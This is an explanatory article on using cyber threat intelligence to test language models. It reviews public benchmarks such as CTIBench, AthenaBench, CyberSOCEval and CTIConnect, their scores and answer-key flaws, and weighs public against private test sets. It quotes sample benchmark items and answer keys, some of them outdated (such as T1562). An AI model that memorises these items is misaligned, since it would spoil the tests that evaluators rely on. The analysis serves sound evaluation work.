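# Cyber threat intelligence as a custom dataset for testing language models on security tasks

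## What threat intelligence is and how it becomes a test for language models

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is collected and analysed information about the people who attack computer systems, the methods they use and the traces they leave. Defenders use it to recognise attacks in progress, decide which software flaws to fix first and warn other organisations. Much of it is text, so security teams have begun to give some of the reading and sorting to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These teams need to know how well the models perform, and they can use threat intelligence itself to test them. It contains facts to ask about, reports to read and the machine records of real attacks on which the reports are based.

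In its 2016 guide to sharing cyber threat information, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines threat information as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. It defines threat intelligence as threat information that someone has analysed, interpreted or enriched so that others can base decisions on it. For example, an internet address in a firewall log becomes threat intelligence once an analyst establishes that it belongs to a server controlling malicious software, and perhaps who runs that server. Each step from log entry to finding depends on someone's judgement, so the answer key of a test built from threat intelligence (the answers that the evaluator treats as correct) reflects those judgements, including any mistakes.

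Security companies, governments and organisations' own incident teams produce most of this intelligence. Security companies observe attacks through their products on customers' machines and their investigations for clients. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes how some security companies and membership groups sell feeds of attack traces, while independent researchers and national agencies provide theirs for free. Governments also issue alerts and maintain public databases of software flaws. In NIST's example of an incident team's work, the team finds malicious files on a compromised system, records their names, sizes and digital fingerprints, and passes these to the administrators who search the other machines. In-house records are often the most detailed and the least shared, partly because logs can reveal to an attacker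 what the defenders are able to detect. The published record therefore covers only the intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to describe.

### An invented incident report

The report below is fictitious, including the company, the group and the vulnerability number, but it is typical of what an incident team might write.

> On 3 September 2026 an intruder broke into a file-transfer server at Ardmoor Freight, a logistics company. At 02:14 the intruder sent a crafted web request that exploited CVE-2026-0000, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run operating-system commands on the server without logging in. At 02:25 the intruder stopped the server's endpoint detection agent, then downloaded a program from florist.example, a small shop's website hosted on a server the intruder had already taken over. Every ten minutes the program (SHA-256: 9f2c7a41e0b85d36c1f47e92a8d0635bb47c19ef20d6a83e5f719c04be82d7a6)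 contacted 203.0.113.45, a server the intruder had rented. Ardmoor's incident team suspects the group Quiet Heron, with moderate confidence. The program shares code with one the group used in 2025, and the group has attacked two other freight companies.

The long string is a hash, a fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The hash, the internet address and the domain name are all indicators of compromise, meaning traces that point to an attack. Paine and colleagues rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, an ordering practitioners call the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes are at the bottom because each identifies one exact file, and an attacker can get a new hash by recompiling the program or making a trivial change to it. Addresses and domain names are harder to replace, and an attacker's working habits are the hardest to change. A question that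 asks a model to recall a hash therefore tests its memory of a fact that is useful only for a short time.

How a defender should respond to an indicator also depends on whose infrastructure it identifies. Ardmoor can block 203.0.113.45 outright because the intruder rented it, but florist.example belongs to a legitimate business that is itself a victim. In *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, a study of models that extract information from threat reports, the security company SentinelOne favours blocking traffic to attacker-controlled infrastructure and hunting for related domains, but using narrower, reversible filtering for a hijacked legitimate site.

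Two sentences in the Ardmoor report describe behaviour, which analysts classify using a shared vocabulary called ATT&CK. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains this public catalogue of attacker techniques from observations of real attacks. Each technique has an identifier and belongs to one or more tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. Version 20 was released on 13 October 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its section on enterprise systems. The crafted web request is an example of T1190, which MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) describes as exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system to get into a network. Stopping the detection agent falls under T1685, the subject of MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026).

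A year earlier, the correct label for stopping the agent would have been T1562, Impair Defenses, or one of its sub-techniques. Version 19 of the catalogue, which MITRE released in April 2026, retired that entry and moved its contents. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains how to find and correct detection rules that still carry old labels. It also warns that MITRE reused the identifier TA0005, formerly the tactic Defense Evasion, for a new tactic named Stealth. Answer keys need the same updates. If an evaluator leaves T1562 in the key, a model that gives the current label will be marked wrong. A program that only checks whether identifiers still exist will not detect that TA0005 has changed meaning.

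Three further standards describe the flaw in the server. CVE is the public list of known vulnerabilities, with one record for each (CVE Program, *About CVE*). CWE is the catalogue of the weakness types behind them, with more than 900 types as of May 2024. Matching a CVE record to its CWE type means separating the cause of a flaw from its effects. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), a set of CTI tests for language models, gives an example from MITRE. The record for a flaw in the media program BubbleUPnP lists several effects, including letting an attacker read files and capture login data, but the phrase "XML External Entity Processing" identifies the cause as CWE-611, a weakness in how software handles references inside XML files. By the same reasoning, the Ardmoor flaw is CWE-78, OS command injection, because the software passes text from a stranger to the operating system as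 a command.

Even here, the answer key reflects a convention. Many keys come from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose staff assign weakness types from a subset of the full CWE list. If a model chooses a more exact type from outside that subset, its answer can be right about the flaw but not match the key.

CVSS is the standard for scoring a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3, which Alam and colleagues use, a formula calculates the base score from eight judgements: whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to take some action, whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. The Ardmoor flaw takes the worst value on every one except spread, which gives 9.8. If the attacker needed an ordinary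 user's login, the score would be 8.8. That change moves the flaw from "critical" (9.0 and above) to "high" (7.0 to 8.9) on the NVD's scale, so a model that misreads one phrase in a description can give a flaw the wrong repair priority. Version 4.0 of the standard came out in November 2023, so a question about severity has to specify the version.

The last part of the report is attribution, naming the group responsible for an attack. Analysts infer it from the indicators, the techniques, the choice of victim and sometimes the political setting. Alam and colleagues write that this is hard because attackers evade detection, share tools and change their methods, while the evidence is incomplete and analysts have biases. The attribution to Quiet Heron faces similar problems. Shared code would be strong evidence if only one group had the code, but groups copy and trade programs, and an interest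 in freight companies is hardly distinctive. An answer key that lists "Quiet Heron" would therefore record what Ardmoor's team believed. A careful evaluator would also record the "moderate confidence" and accept the other names that security companies use for the group.

### Three forms of test

An evaluator could use the Ardmoor incident in three ways, which differ in what the model receives.

One kind of test has the model answer a question from memory, with no other material to consult. The question might ask which ATT&CK technique covers an intruder who stops a server's detection agent. Such questions are quick to write in bulk and easy to mark, especially if they are multiple choice. They measure what the model retained from its training. The model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know security, or only because its training data predate April 2026 and it still answers T1562. Even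 a right answer is weak evidence that the model would recognise the behaviour in a log where nobody has described it.

In one kind of test, the model answers questions about a report it is given. A question such as "Which of these network locations did the attacker control, and which belonged to another victim?" requires the model to understand the report. Asking it to list the internet addresses and hashes is a poor test because, as SentinelOne notes, ordinary pattern-matching software already extracts these accurately. SentinelOne's test set consists of 343 indicators and 1,859 labels describing their context, such as the role an indicator played in the attack. The company used it to compare models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but calls the results preliminary because the set is small.

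If the report is public, the model may also have seen it in training and may answer from memory instead of reading it. One precaution is a closed-book check, in which the evaluator asks the question without providing the report. For their attribution test, Alam and colleagues took 50 reports by security companies and replaced the names of the groups and their malware campaigns with placeholders. This removes the most obvious clue, though a model might still recognise a famous intrusion from its other details.

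In a task done on recorded data, the model gets telemetry, the activity that networks, computers and sensors record automatically, and has to work out the account of the incident itself. According to NIST's inventory, network logs hold items such as times, source and destination addresses and whether the firewall allowed a connection, while the computers themselves can supply running processes, file changes and command histories. For Ardmoor, the evaluator might provide a week of these records and a tool for searching them, then ask how the intruder got in and which machines need attention.

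According to MITRE's entry for T1190, a defender would look for abnormal requests to a public server, then a burst of errors, then the server program starting a command shell, then a connection from the server to an outside address. No single record proves an intrusion, so the model has to connect records across different logs and among many innocent events. T1685 adds another difficulty, because one sign of a disabled detection agent is the absence of expected records. Anyone reading the Ardmoor report learns in one sentence that the agent stopped at 02:25, but the telemetry may show only that the server stopped sending records.

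### Custom, private and public datasets

A custom dataset is a test set that an evaluator builds for its own purpose. It can be public, meaning anyone can see it, or private, meaning its owner withholds the questions and answers from the public and from the companies that develop models.

A custom dataset can be public, though people often assume that "custom" implies "secret". Alam and colleagues built *CTIBench* to fill a gap they saw in existing tests, then published both data and code. If Ardmoor's incident team wrote 200 questions about its own intrusions, the set would be custom even if the team put it online the next day. A dataset can also be private without being custom, as when a company pays an outside firm to run that firm's secret test, which nobody built for the company's needs.

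People who share threat intelligence commonly label it under the Traffic Light Protocol, which ranges from "clear", for material that the recipient may pass to anyone, to "red", for material that must stay within the original exchange. Questions that quote a "red" report therefore cannot go into a public dataset. Even if the team keeps its questions private, a published report they are based on may be in a model's training data, which is a form of what evaluators call contamination.

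### Three decisions that rest on such tests

Evaluators usually run these tests to help decide which model to buy, whether to trust a model with analysts' work, or whether a model is too dangerous to release, and each of these decisions requires different evidence.

To compare language models fairly, a buyer needs to test them all on the same questions under the same conditions, using material similar to the buyer's own, and to consider price and speed alongside the scores. The absolute scores matter less than the ranking, since a question too hard for every model does little to change their order.

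An organisation deciding whether to trust a model with analysts' work needs to know how well the model performs in absolute terms, because even the best model on the market may miss too much. It needs to know how often the model errs on the organisation's own cases, which errors it makes and whether a human would catch them in time. The type of error matters because a recommendation to block florist.example loses a shop some visitors, while overlooking the silent server leaves the intruder in the network.

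Scores on multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how well a model can do an analyst's job. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that illustrate this. In one, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91.25% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24%. The other followed the stages of an analyst's real work, from sorting incoming material through deeper searches to drafting a report, and no model described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard analysts found acceptable. The results can't be compared exactly because the studies set different tasks, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, but the contrast is still a good reason not to infer one ability from the other.

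Developers, and sometimes governments, decide whether to release a model by judging whether it could materially help someone cause serious harm. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that T1685 is the label for disabling security tools. The relevant evidence is whether the model can carry out the steps of an attack, and how much it adds to what attackers can already do without it. Threat intelligence helps by recording which techniques attackers use in practice and, increasingly, where they use language models to carry them out. MITRE's entry for T1190 now includes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to exploit a flaw in a tax authority's server. Because such records concern models already on the market, the developer of an unreleased model also has to test it on attack tasks.

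## The public datasets and what each one measures

CTIBench set the pattern for much of the public testing of language models on threat intelligence. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology released it in 2024, and three later datasets either extend it or were designed to cover what it omits. Alam and colleagues count 4,610 questions in five tasks: 2,500 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, 1,000 vulnerability descriptions to match with a CWE weakness type, 1,000 to rate for severity under CVSS, 60 malware descriptions to label with ATT&CK techniques, and 50 reports to attribute to a threat group.

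*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that the same researchers built with a company, Athena Security Group. It keeps the five tasks, fills them with newer material and adds a sixth on how to stop an attack, for 8,100 questions in all. The researchers' software draws records directly from the NVD and ATT&CK, so they can produce a new edition with little manual work. They released only 950 of the questions at first, but *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of security tests, counts all 8,100 as public.

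The audit also provides newer scores for both datasets. In spring 2026 Berriche and colleagues tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, though stronger models have come out since. They tested the models under each dataset's own procedure and under a common one, which changed some prompts and model settings as well as the marking and so required new answers. The 2026 figures below follow the datasets' own procedures except where the text mentions the common one. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, comparable scores on either dataset differ by at most five points between the two procedures.

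### Knowledge questions

Nearly all of CTIBench's multiple-choice questions come from MITRE's catalogues. Alam and colleagues list 1,578 questions from MITRE, 750 from CWE, and 72 from standards, regulations and public quizzes. These counts add up to 100 fewer than the stated total. GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly in 2024, compared with 25% for guessing. In 2026 GPT-5.4 got 78.3% and Sonnet 4.6 got 83.6%.

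Flawed questions cause some of the remaining errors. One asks, "Which mitigation strategy aims to create an allowlist for valid input?" The options are to use canonicalised data, assume all input is malicious, test the decoding process or perform regular audits. None mentions an allowlist. The answer key gives "Assume all input is malicious", apparently because CWE entries use that sentence to introduce the advice to accept only known-good input. All five models in the 2024 study chose canonicalised data, as a competent engineer might.

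Another question asks for the identifier of System Information Discovery and offers T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428. The answer key gives T1426, which comes from ATT&CK's catalogue of attacks on mobile devices. The question doesn't mention mobile devices, and in the better-known enterprise catalogue the technique with that name was T1082, which is not an option. This is also one of 293 questions, out of 2,500, that all five models got wrong. An evaluator who uses the set should read those questions before blaming the models.

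Alam and colleagues also asked the models to reason before answering, but this didn't consistently raise scores. The researchers suggest this may be because the task depends mainly on memory. The models did better on CWE than on ATT&CK, which changes more often.

AthenaBench has 3,000 five-option knowledge questions written for someone with three to five years' experience. They require more practical judgement, but some are easy to guess. One asks how to contain the KONNI malware after it has altered a Windows component, ComSysApp, to load a malicious library. The right answer is to disable and audit ComSysApp and block the library. No other option mentions ComSysApp, so a careful reader who had never heard of KONNI could pick the right answer. GPT-5 scored 92.0% in 2025, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.3% and 92.5%. The questions can still identify a weak model, but they are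 of little use for ranking models that score this high.

### Weakness types and severity

Both datasets ask models to read a CVE description and name the CWE type. The difficulty depends on how clearly the description identifies the weakness. One CTIBench item concerns Maccms 10, a content management system, and its description calls the flaw "cross-site scripting (XSS)". The model only has to know that cross-site scripting is CWE-79, and all five models in the 2024 study did. A second item describes a flaw that lets a remote user into a SonicWall management system "using existing SSH key" (SSH is a common method of remote login). Two models answered CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, which is a sensible reading. The dataset's listed answer is CWE-1188, an insecure default setting, which no model gave.

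Scores on this task have barely changed. GPT-4 matched 72.0% of CTIBench's answer keys in 2024, while GPT-5.4 matched 74.0% and Sonnet 4.6 matched 75.5% in 2026. On AthenaBench's 2,000 vulnerabilities, which the NVD published between January and July 2025, GPT-5 scored 71.6%, GPT-5.4 71.0% and Sonnet 4.6 73.7%. Models improved a lot at other work in those two years, so the answer keys probably explain the plateau. Many of the remaining errors may be disagreements with the NVD over how to label an ambiguous flaw. This would fit the result for RedSage-Qwen3, a small model specialised in security, which scored 75.7% on CTIBench under the audit's common procedure, slightly above Sonnet 4.6's 75.4% and GPT-5.4's 74.2%. A high score is good evidence that a model labels flaws as the NVD does, which is useful to anyone who maintains such records, but weaker evidence that the model understands the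 flaws.

Memorizing older records doesn't seem to help models much on CTIBench. Alam and colleagues drew its items from 2024, after the tested models' training data ended, then repeated the test with vulnerabilities from 2021. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the 2021 set.

To rate severity, the model makes the eight CVSS judgements and a program calculates the score. CTIBench reports the average difference between that score and the official one. The best model of 2024, Gemini 1.5, was off by 1.09 points. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.98 and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.80, which is still enough to move many flaws between "high" and "critical". In 2024 all the models overrated severity more often than they underrated it, which wastes repair time but is safer than underrating it.

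Because the measure compares only final scores, errors in the judgements can cancel out. One item describes a flaw that lets someone who already has system privileges crash a device. The official judgement is high damage to availability and none to integrity, which gives a score of 4.4. Alam and colleagues show that GPT-3.5's answer was high damage to integrity and none to availability. The CVSS formula weights the two equally, so this answer also scores 4.4 and counts as perfect. Llama 3 70B's answer was high damage to both, which was off by 1.6 points even though it contained only one mistake and GPT-3.5's contained two.

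AthenaBench turns the average error into a percentage by dividing it by 7.7, the range of scores in the dataset, and subtracting the result from one. Sonnet 4.6's 88.6% corresponds to an average error of about 0.9 points. A model that was off by two points on average would still get 74%.

### Techniques and mitigations

CTIBench's technique task has the model list every ATT&CK technique in a description of malicious software. The description of Janicab, a program that attacks Macs, mentions audio recording, screenshots, a scheduled job that restarts the program and a valid Apple developer certificate that makes it look trustworthy. The answer key lists one technique for each of these four features. Alam and colleagues score the lists with F1, which combines the share of the model's techniques that are correct with the share of the correct techniques that it found. A model that gave three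 of Janicab's four techniques and one wrong one would score 0.75.

GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.64 in 2024. Berriche and colleagues gave credit only for a complete and exact list, and by that rule GPT-5.4 got three of the 60 descriptions right and Sonnet 4.6 got five. These results can't be compared with the 2024 figure because the scoring differs. F1 is more useful to an analyst who checks a model's suggestions, while anyone filing the labels unchecked needs the stricter count.

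AthenaBench simplifies the task to one technique per scenario and has 500 scenarios. In its published example, an attacker stops a server's endpoint protection, changes its settings so that scanning won't restart, and turns off event recording. The answer key lists T1562, which was correct in 2025 but is now out of date. GPT-5 scored 76.0% on the task in 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 68.6% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.2%. GPT-5 ran with its default reasoning and the 2026 run used different settings, so the lower score does not establish that GPT-5.4 is worse at the task.

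In the mitigation task, the model reads another 500 scenarios and identifies which of MITRE's numbered defensive measures apply. In one scenario, an intruder with administrator rights uses a Windows scheduling command to run a program at three in the morning. The answer key lists four measures: managing user accounts, managing privileged accounts, configuring the operating system and auditing. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 32.6% in 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.1%.

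A model can give good advice and still score low on this task. In another scenario, an intruder plugs a TinyPilot, a device that lets someone operate a computer over a network, into a workstation. GPT-5 recommended dividing the network into segments so that nobody could reach the device, but the expected answer was to limit which hardware people can install. A defender might reasonably do both. GPT-5 gave the expected answer once it could search the web and find the ATT&CK page. The task measures how closely a model's advice matches MITRE's list, so an organisation needs its own engineers to judge whether the advice would work.

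### Attribution

In CTIBench's attribution task, the model reads a report with the group's name removed and has to name the group. Alam and colleagues accept aliases, so "OilRig" is correct for a report on CHRYSENE. A second, looser score also credits plausible answers. When GPT-4 mistook MuddyWater for APT35, the answer counted as plausible because both groups operate from Iran and have similar targets. GPT-4 scored 52% on the strict measure and 86% on the loose one. In 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 74% on the strict measure and 86% on the loose one, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% and 94%.

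AthenaBench's version is much harder. It has 100 items, each giving a list of facts about a group instead of the full report. GPT-5 named 39% of the groups in 2025, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 named 33% and Sonnet 4.6 named 47%. Each model still scored 40 points lower on AthenaBench under the audit's common procedure, which accepts aliases on both datasets, so differences in how the datasets treat aliases don't explain the gap. The lists may leave out useful detail, or the models may have learned CTIBench's older reports in training. Nobody has tested which matters more, so neither score can be used as a measure of a model's general ability to attribute attacks.

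AthenaBench's published example also shows how an attribution question can be answered from memory. It lists three malicious programs, VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, and the answer is APT41. A model that recalls that APT41 uses TOUGHPROGRESS can answer without any other evidence.

Alam and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by comparing each model's accuracy on reports from before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4 got 18 of the 31 earlier reports right (58%) and 8 of the 19 later ones (42%), but these samples are too small to rule out chance.

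### Questions about a supplied report

SEvenLLM, which Ji and colleagues released in 2024, tests how well a model handles the text of a report. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a collection of 8,485 threat reports for training security models, with a separate test of 1,300 questions in English and Chinese. It covers 28 kinds of task, 13 that test understanding and 15 that have the model write something. For the Ardmoor report, an understanding task might be to extract the attacker's tools and targets, and a writing task might be to summarise the incident for a manager.

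A high score on SEvenLLM would indicate that a model can extract facts from a single report and restate them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTIConnect* that SEvenLLM's tasks never require a second report and that its published evaluation covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The 2026 audit did not include SEvenLLM. It is most useful to organisations that read Chinese-language intelligence, since the other datasets rely mainly on English sources.

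Meta and the security company CrowdStrike built CyberSOCEval for people who work in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Half of it covers analysing malicious software. The other half, on threat intelligence, has 588 questions about 45 reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies. The model sees each report as page images and chooses from up to six options, several of which may be right. It gets credit only if it selects all the right options and no others, so guessing would score about 1.7%.

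The questions are meant to test inferences that aren't stated in the report. Deason and colleagues give the pattern "How does MalwareX's use of VulnerabilityY impact IndustryZ?", which requires the model to link malware to a vulnerability and the vulnerability to the businesses exposed to it. A few questions depend on an image. For one about how an attacker first got into victims' machines, the answer is in a screenshot of a social media post with malicious QR codes. All six models in that comparison answered it correctly from the page images. Only OpenAI's o3 did so from the extracted text, and when the models received both, three of the six got it wrong.

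The picture question is an exception. Overall, models in 2025 scored between 43% and 53% from images and five to ten points higher from text. Adding the images to the text did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. A team that plans to give a model PDF reports should therefore extract the text first, but check separately how the model handles diagrams. Models with extended reasoning did not score much higher than others, unlike in mathematics and programming. These results predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score.

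Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, which could favour Llama models, although security experts reviewed every question. Deason and colleagues offer the test as a way to compare systems and advise against reading a score as a forecast of accuracy in daily use. They expect organisations will still want their own test sets.

### Searching across several kinds of source

CTIConnect, earlier called CTIArena, tests whether a model can find and combine material from several sources, as analysts usually do. It draws on CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, CAPEC (a catalogue of attack patterns), and 321 reports from 35 sources. Its 1,860 questions cover nine tasks of three kinds. In 1,139 questions, the model links an entry in one catalogue to its counterpart in another, such as a weakness type to an attack that exploits it. In 380, it matches a passage from a report to catalogue entries, such as "the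 adversary harvested credentials from memory" to T1003.001, the technique for stealing passwords from a particular Windows process. In the other 341, it combines reports from different companies about the same group, program or campaign.

The last kind is hard because companies use different names for the same attackers. Some call one group APT29, while others call it Cozy Bear or Nobelium, so an ordinary search for one name can miss reports that use another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Magniber, a program that encrypts files for ransom. A reader has to connect reports from 2017, 2021 and 2023 to see that it remained in use for six years while its targets and methods changed.

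Ten models were tested in up to three conditions. In the first, the model had no outside help. In the second, software searched the collection using the question's own words and gave the model the closest matches. In the third, the search was adapted to each kind of task. For links between catalogues, the model first rewrote the question in the target catalogue's vocabulary. For passages from reports, it split the text into single actions and searched for each one. For questions that needed several reports, the software resolved aliases and then matched names.

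On tasks that link entries between catalogues, the models' average score was 4.5% without search, about 65% with ordinary search and 97% with adapted search. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, scored 91% on matching CVE records to weakness types with adapted search, while GPT-5 scored only 75% with ordinary search. A high score on these tasks mostly reflects the quality of the search system, so a buyer who tests a model without search will learn little from them.

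The 4.5% baseline calls for some caution because it includes naming a CWE type from a CVE description, on which GPT-5 scored 15% without search. GPT-5 scored 71.6%, also without search, on what appears to be the same task in AthenaBench. The question wording or the marking presumably differs, and the low baseline makes search look more valuable than it would on AthenaBench's version.

Search can also lower scores. When GPT-5 matched report passages to ATT&CK techniques, it scored 83% from memory, 74% with ordinary search and 90% with adapted search. Ordinary search returned techniques that resembled the passage but didn't belong to it, and GPT-5 included them in its answers. Combining reports remained difficult in every condition. Even with adapted search, the average score was 55.3%, and it was 39% on tracing how a malicious program evolved. GPT-5 had the best overall result, 81.4% on a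 subset of 691 questions and 77.9% on the full set.

### Which tasks need analysis

The table compares the datasets by task. A dash means the 2026 audit did not include the dataset. The CTIConnect scores are averages across ten models with adapted search, on the 691-question subset.

| Dataset and task | Questions | Best score at release | GPT-5.4 / Sonnet 4.6 in 2026 | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
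| CTIBench: knowledge | 2,500 | 71.0% | 78.3% / 83.6% | Recall |
| CTIBench: weakness type | 1,000 | 72.0% | 74.0% / 75.5% | Analysis, and knowing the NVD's habits |
| CTIBench: severity | 1,000 | 1.09 points off | 0.98 / 0.80 points off | Analysis |
| CTIBench: techniques | 60 | F1 of 0.64 | 5.0% / 8.3% (exact lists only) | Analysis |
| CTIBench: attribution | 50 | 52% | 74% / 86% | Recall and analysis |
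| AthenaBench: knowledge | 3,000 | 92.0% | 91.3% / 92.5% | Recall, some judgement |
| AthenaBench: weakness type | 2,000 | 71.6% | 71.0% / 73.7% | Analysis, and knowing the NVD's habits |
| AthenaBench: severity | 2,000 | 85.4% | 85.8% / 88.6% | Analysis |
| AthenaBench: techniques | 500 | 76.2% | 68.6% / 82.2% | Analysis |
| AthenaBench: mitigations | 500 | F1 of 32.6% | 40.7% / 60.1% | Recall of MITRE's list |
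| AthenaBench: attribution | 100 | 39% | 33% / 47% | Recall and analysis |
| SEvenLLM | 1,300 | Small models only | – | Reading and summarising |
| CyberSOCEval: threat intelligence | 588 | 53% from images | – | Analysis of a supplied report |
| CTIConnect: linking catalogues | 1,139 | 97% | – | Search |
| CTIConnect: labelling passages | 380 | 58.5% | – | Analysis and search |
| CTIConnect: combining reports | 341 | 55.3% | – | Analysis and search |

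The last column is a judgement, and others have classified questions differently. Berriche and colleagues had four language models sort a sample of questions into recall and analysis, and classed over 95% of AthenaBench as analysis. Yet 3,000 of its 8,100 questions belong to the knowledge task, which Alam and colleagues describe as basic factual retrieval. Berriche and colleagues instructed the models to count a question as analysis if it came with a description that the answerer had to examine first. The Maccms item counts as analysis under that rule, even though its description includes the name of the weakness.

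When Alam and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, its score on attribution rose by 24 points, to 63%, and its score on mitigations rose by 19.3 points, to 51.9%. Its score on techniques rose by only 3.6 points. Much of what GPT-5 lacked on attribution and mitigations was evidently information it could look up. Missing facts were a much smaller part of its trouble with techniques, where the harder step is recognising an action from a description.

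Evaluators can run similar checks on the other datasets, such as a closed-book check on CyberSOCEval, whose reports are public.

### When a public dataset is enough

A public dataset is enough to narrow a list of candidate models if the evaluator runs every candidate under the same settings and the tasks resemble the intended work. AthenaBench closely matches the work of a team that assigns weakness types and severity scores to new vulnerabilities. CyberSOCEval suits a team that mostly reads advisories and company reports. Hardly any team could choose a model well from the knowledge questions alone, because the leading models score nearly the same on AthenaBench's questions and some of CTIBench's questions have doubtful answer keys.

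The gap between models also has to be larger than chance would produce. With 2,000 questions, a score near 72% is uncertain by about two points either way. With CTIBench's 50 attribution reports, a score of 74% is uncertain by about 12 points, and Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 on the strict count is only six reports. CyberSOCEval's 588 questions give a less precise score than 588 independent questions would, because they share 45 reports and a model that misreads one report may fail several questions.

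Because datasets age, an evaluator should check the answer keys against the current ATT&CK catalogue and prefer material newer than the models' training data. AthenaBench's vulnerabilities were new to the models of 2025 but may not be new to those of 2026. Its software can collect more recent ones, which largely solves the problem for weakness types and severity. Attribution is harder to update because someone has to find new reports and remove clues that give away the answer by hand.

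None of these threat-intelligence tasks includes raw telemetry from an organisation's own network. A good score on all of them would not show whether the model could have worked out from Ardmoor's logs that the detection agent had stopped. An organisation that wants a model to investigate incidents therefore has to test it on recorded incidents as well.

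## Choosing between public and private data

CyberSOCEval, released in 2025, draws partly on CrowdStrike's own reports, and anyone can download it. In an August 2026 post, *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, CrowdStrike argued that security teams need something public tests do not provide, which is testing models on real threat intelligence and real telemetry, most of which is private.

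### The case for private data

CrowdStrike's main complaint about public tests is that they never require a model to find a real attacker in real telemetry. It also objects to saturation and contamination. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between the leading models because they all score near 100%. Contamination can occur once questions circulate, because developers can train towards them, directly or indirectly, and the score then reflects familiarity with the test. A bank also faces different attackers from a hospital, so a single public ranking can't serve both.

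The post adds that researchers choose tasks that are easy to score. Finding software flaws is popular because a flaw either exists or doesn't. Yet only 31% of breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability, according to Verizon figures cited by CrowdStrike. Others begin with stolen passwords or deceptive emails, and much of a defender's work starts after the attacker is inside.

CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells threat intelligence and security software, describes itself as well placed to define how AI should be measured, and ends the post with links to its advisory service and a free trial. It gives no measurements to support its claim that tests on real telemetry predict performance at work better than tests on synthetic attacks.

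The complaints are fair, but keeping a dataset private resolves only some of them. Saturation affects AthenaBench's knowledge questions but not its attribution questions, although both are public. Hiding a question doesn't make it harder, so an easy private test will saturate as quickly as an easy public one. A hospital that faces different attackers from a bank needs a custom dataset, but it could publish that dataset. Owners of real telemetry will rarely publish it, because logs of an intrusion reveal employees' names, the layout of the network and the gaps in its defences. A test built on real logs is therefore usually private, whether or not the evaluator wants secrecy. Of these problems, secrecy directly addresses only contamination, and it doesn't fully prevent it.

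### What privacy costs

CTIBench is public, so anyone can see that its question about allowlists has no sensible right answer. The same mistake in a private dataset would lower the models' scores, and no outsider could find out why. The owner might miss it too, since a score of 78% looks plausible with or without a few dozen bad questions.

Other researchers also can't repeat a fully private test, because they see only the score and the owner's description of the test. Even fairly open tests can be hard to repeat. CyberThreat-Eval, which follows the stages of an analyst's work, has public data and code, but all the material comes from one organisation and the experts' marking criteria are only partly published, which Palmieri and colleagues say limits full replication.

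The owner may also have reasons to prefer one result. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies running hidden tests often do business with the developers whose models they rank. They also argue that if a company's experts both write training data and judge the answers, the judging will favour models trained on that data, even if no one cheats, because those models have learned the experts' preferences.

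Security companies could introduce a similar bias. Many sell AI products, and a company could build a test from logs in the format its product handles best, or use its own analysts' verdicts as the answer key. Suppose a company names a hacking group Quiet Heron, then writes a question asking who carried out an attack and forgets to accept other companies' names for the group. A model trained on that company's reports will score higher on that question than an equally good model that learned a rival's name.

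These drawbacks matter more when outsiders have to believe the score. If Ardmoor is choosing a model for its own incident team, it can check its own answer key and doesn't have to convince anyone else. A vendor that advertises a score from its own hidden test is asking buyers to trust it. It can give them more reason to do so by publishing sample questions and its marking rules, and by letting an outside auditor read the full set in confidence. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing models on hidden data, presents this kind of audit as an ideal.

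Publishing the questions has drawbacks too. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes how a widely watched public test encourages developers to keep adjusting prompts and settings, and how such small choices can change which model appears to win. A buyer should therefore also be wary of a developer's own score on a public test, and rerun the test if possible.

### How private questions can have public answers

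Suppose Ardmoor writes 50 questions from its incident report and never publishes the report. Quiet Heron also attacked two other freight companies, and one of them hired a security firm that later published an account identifying the malicious program, the rented server at 203.0.113.45 and the group's habit of stopping detection agents. A model trained on this account can answer several of Ardmoor's questions without having seen Ardmoor's report.

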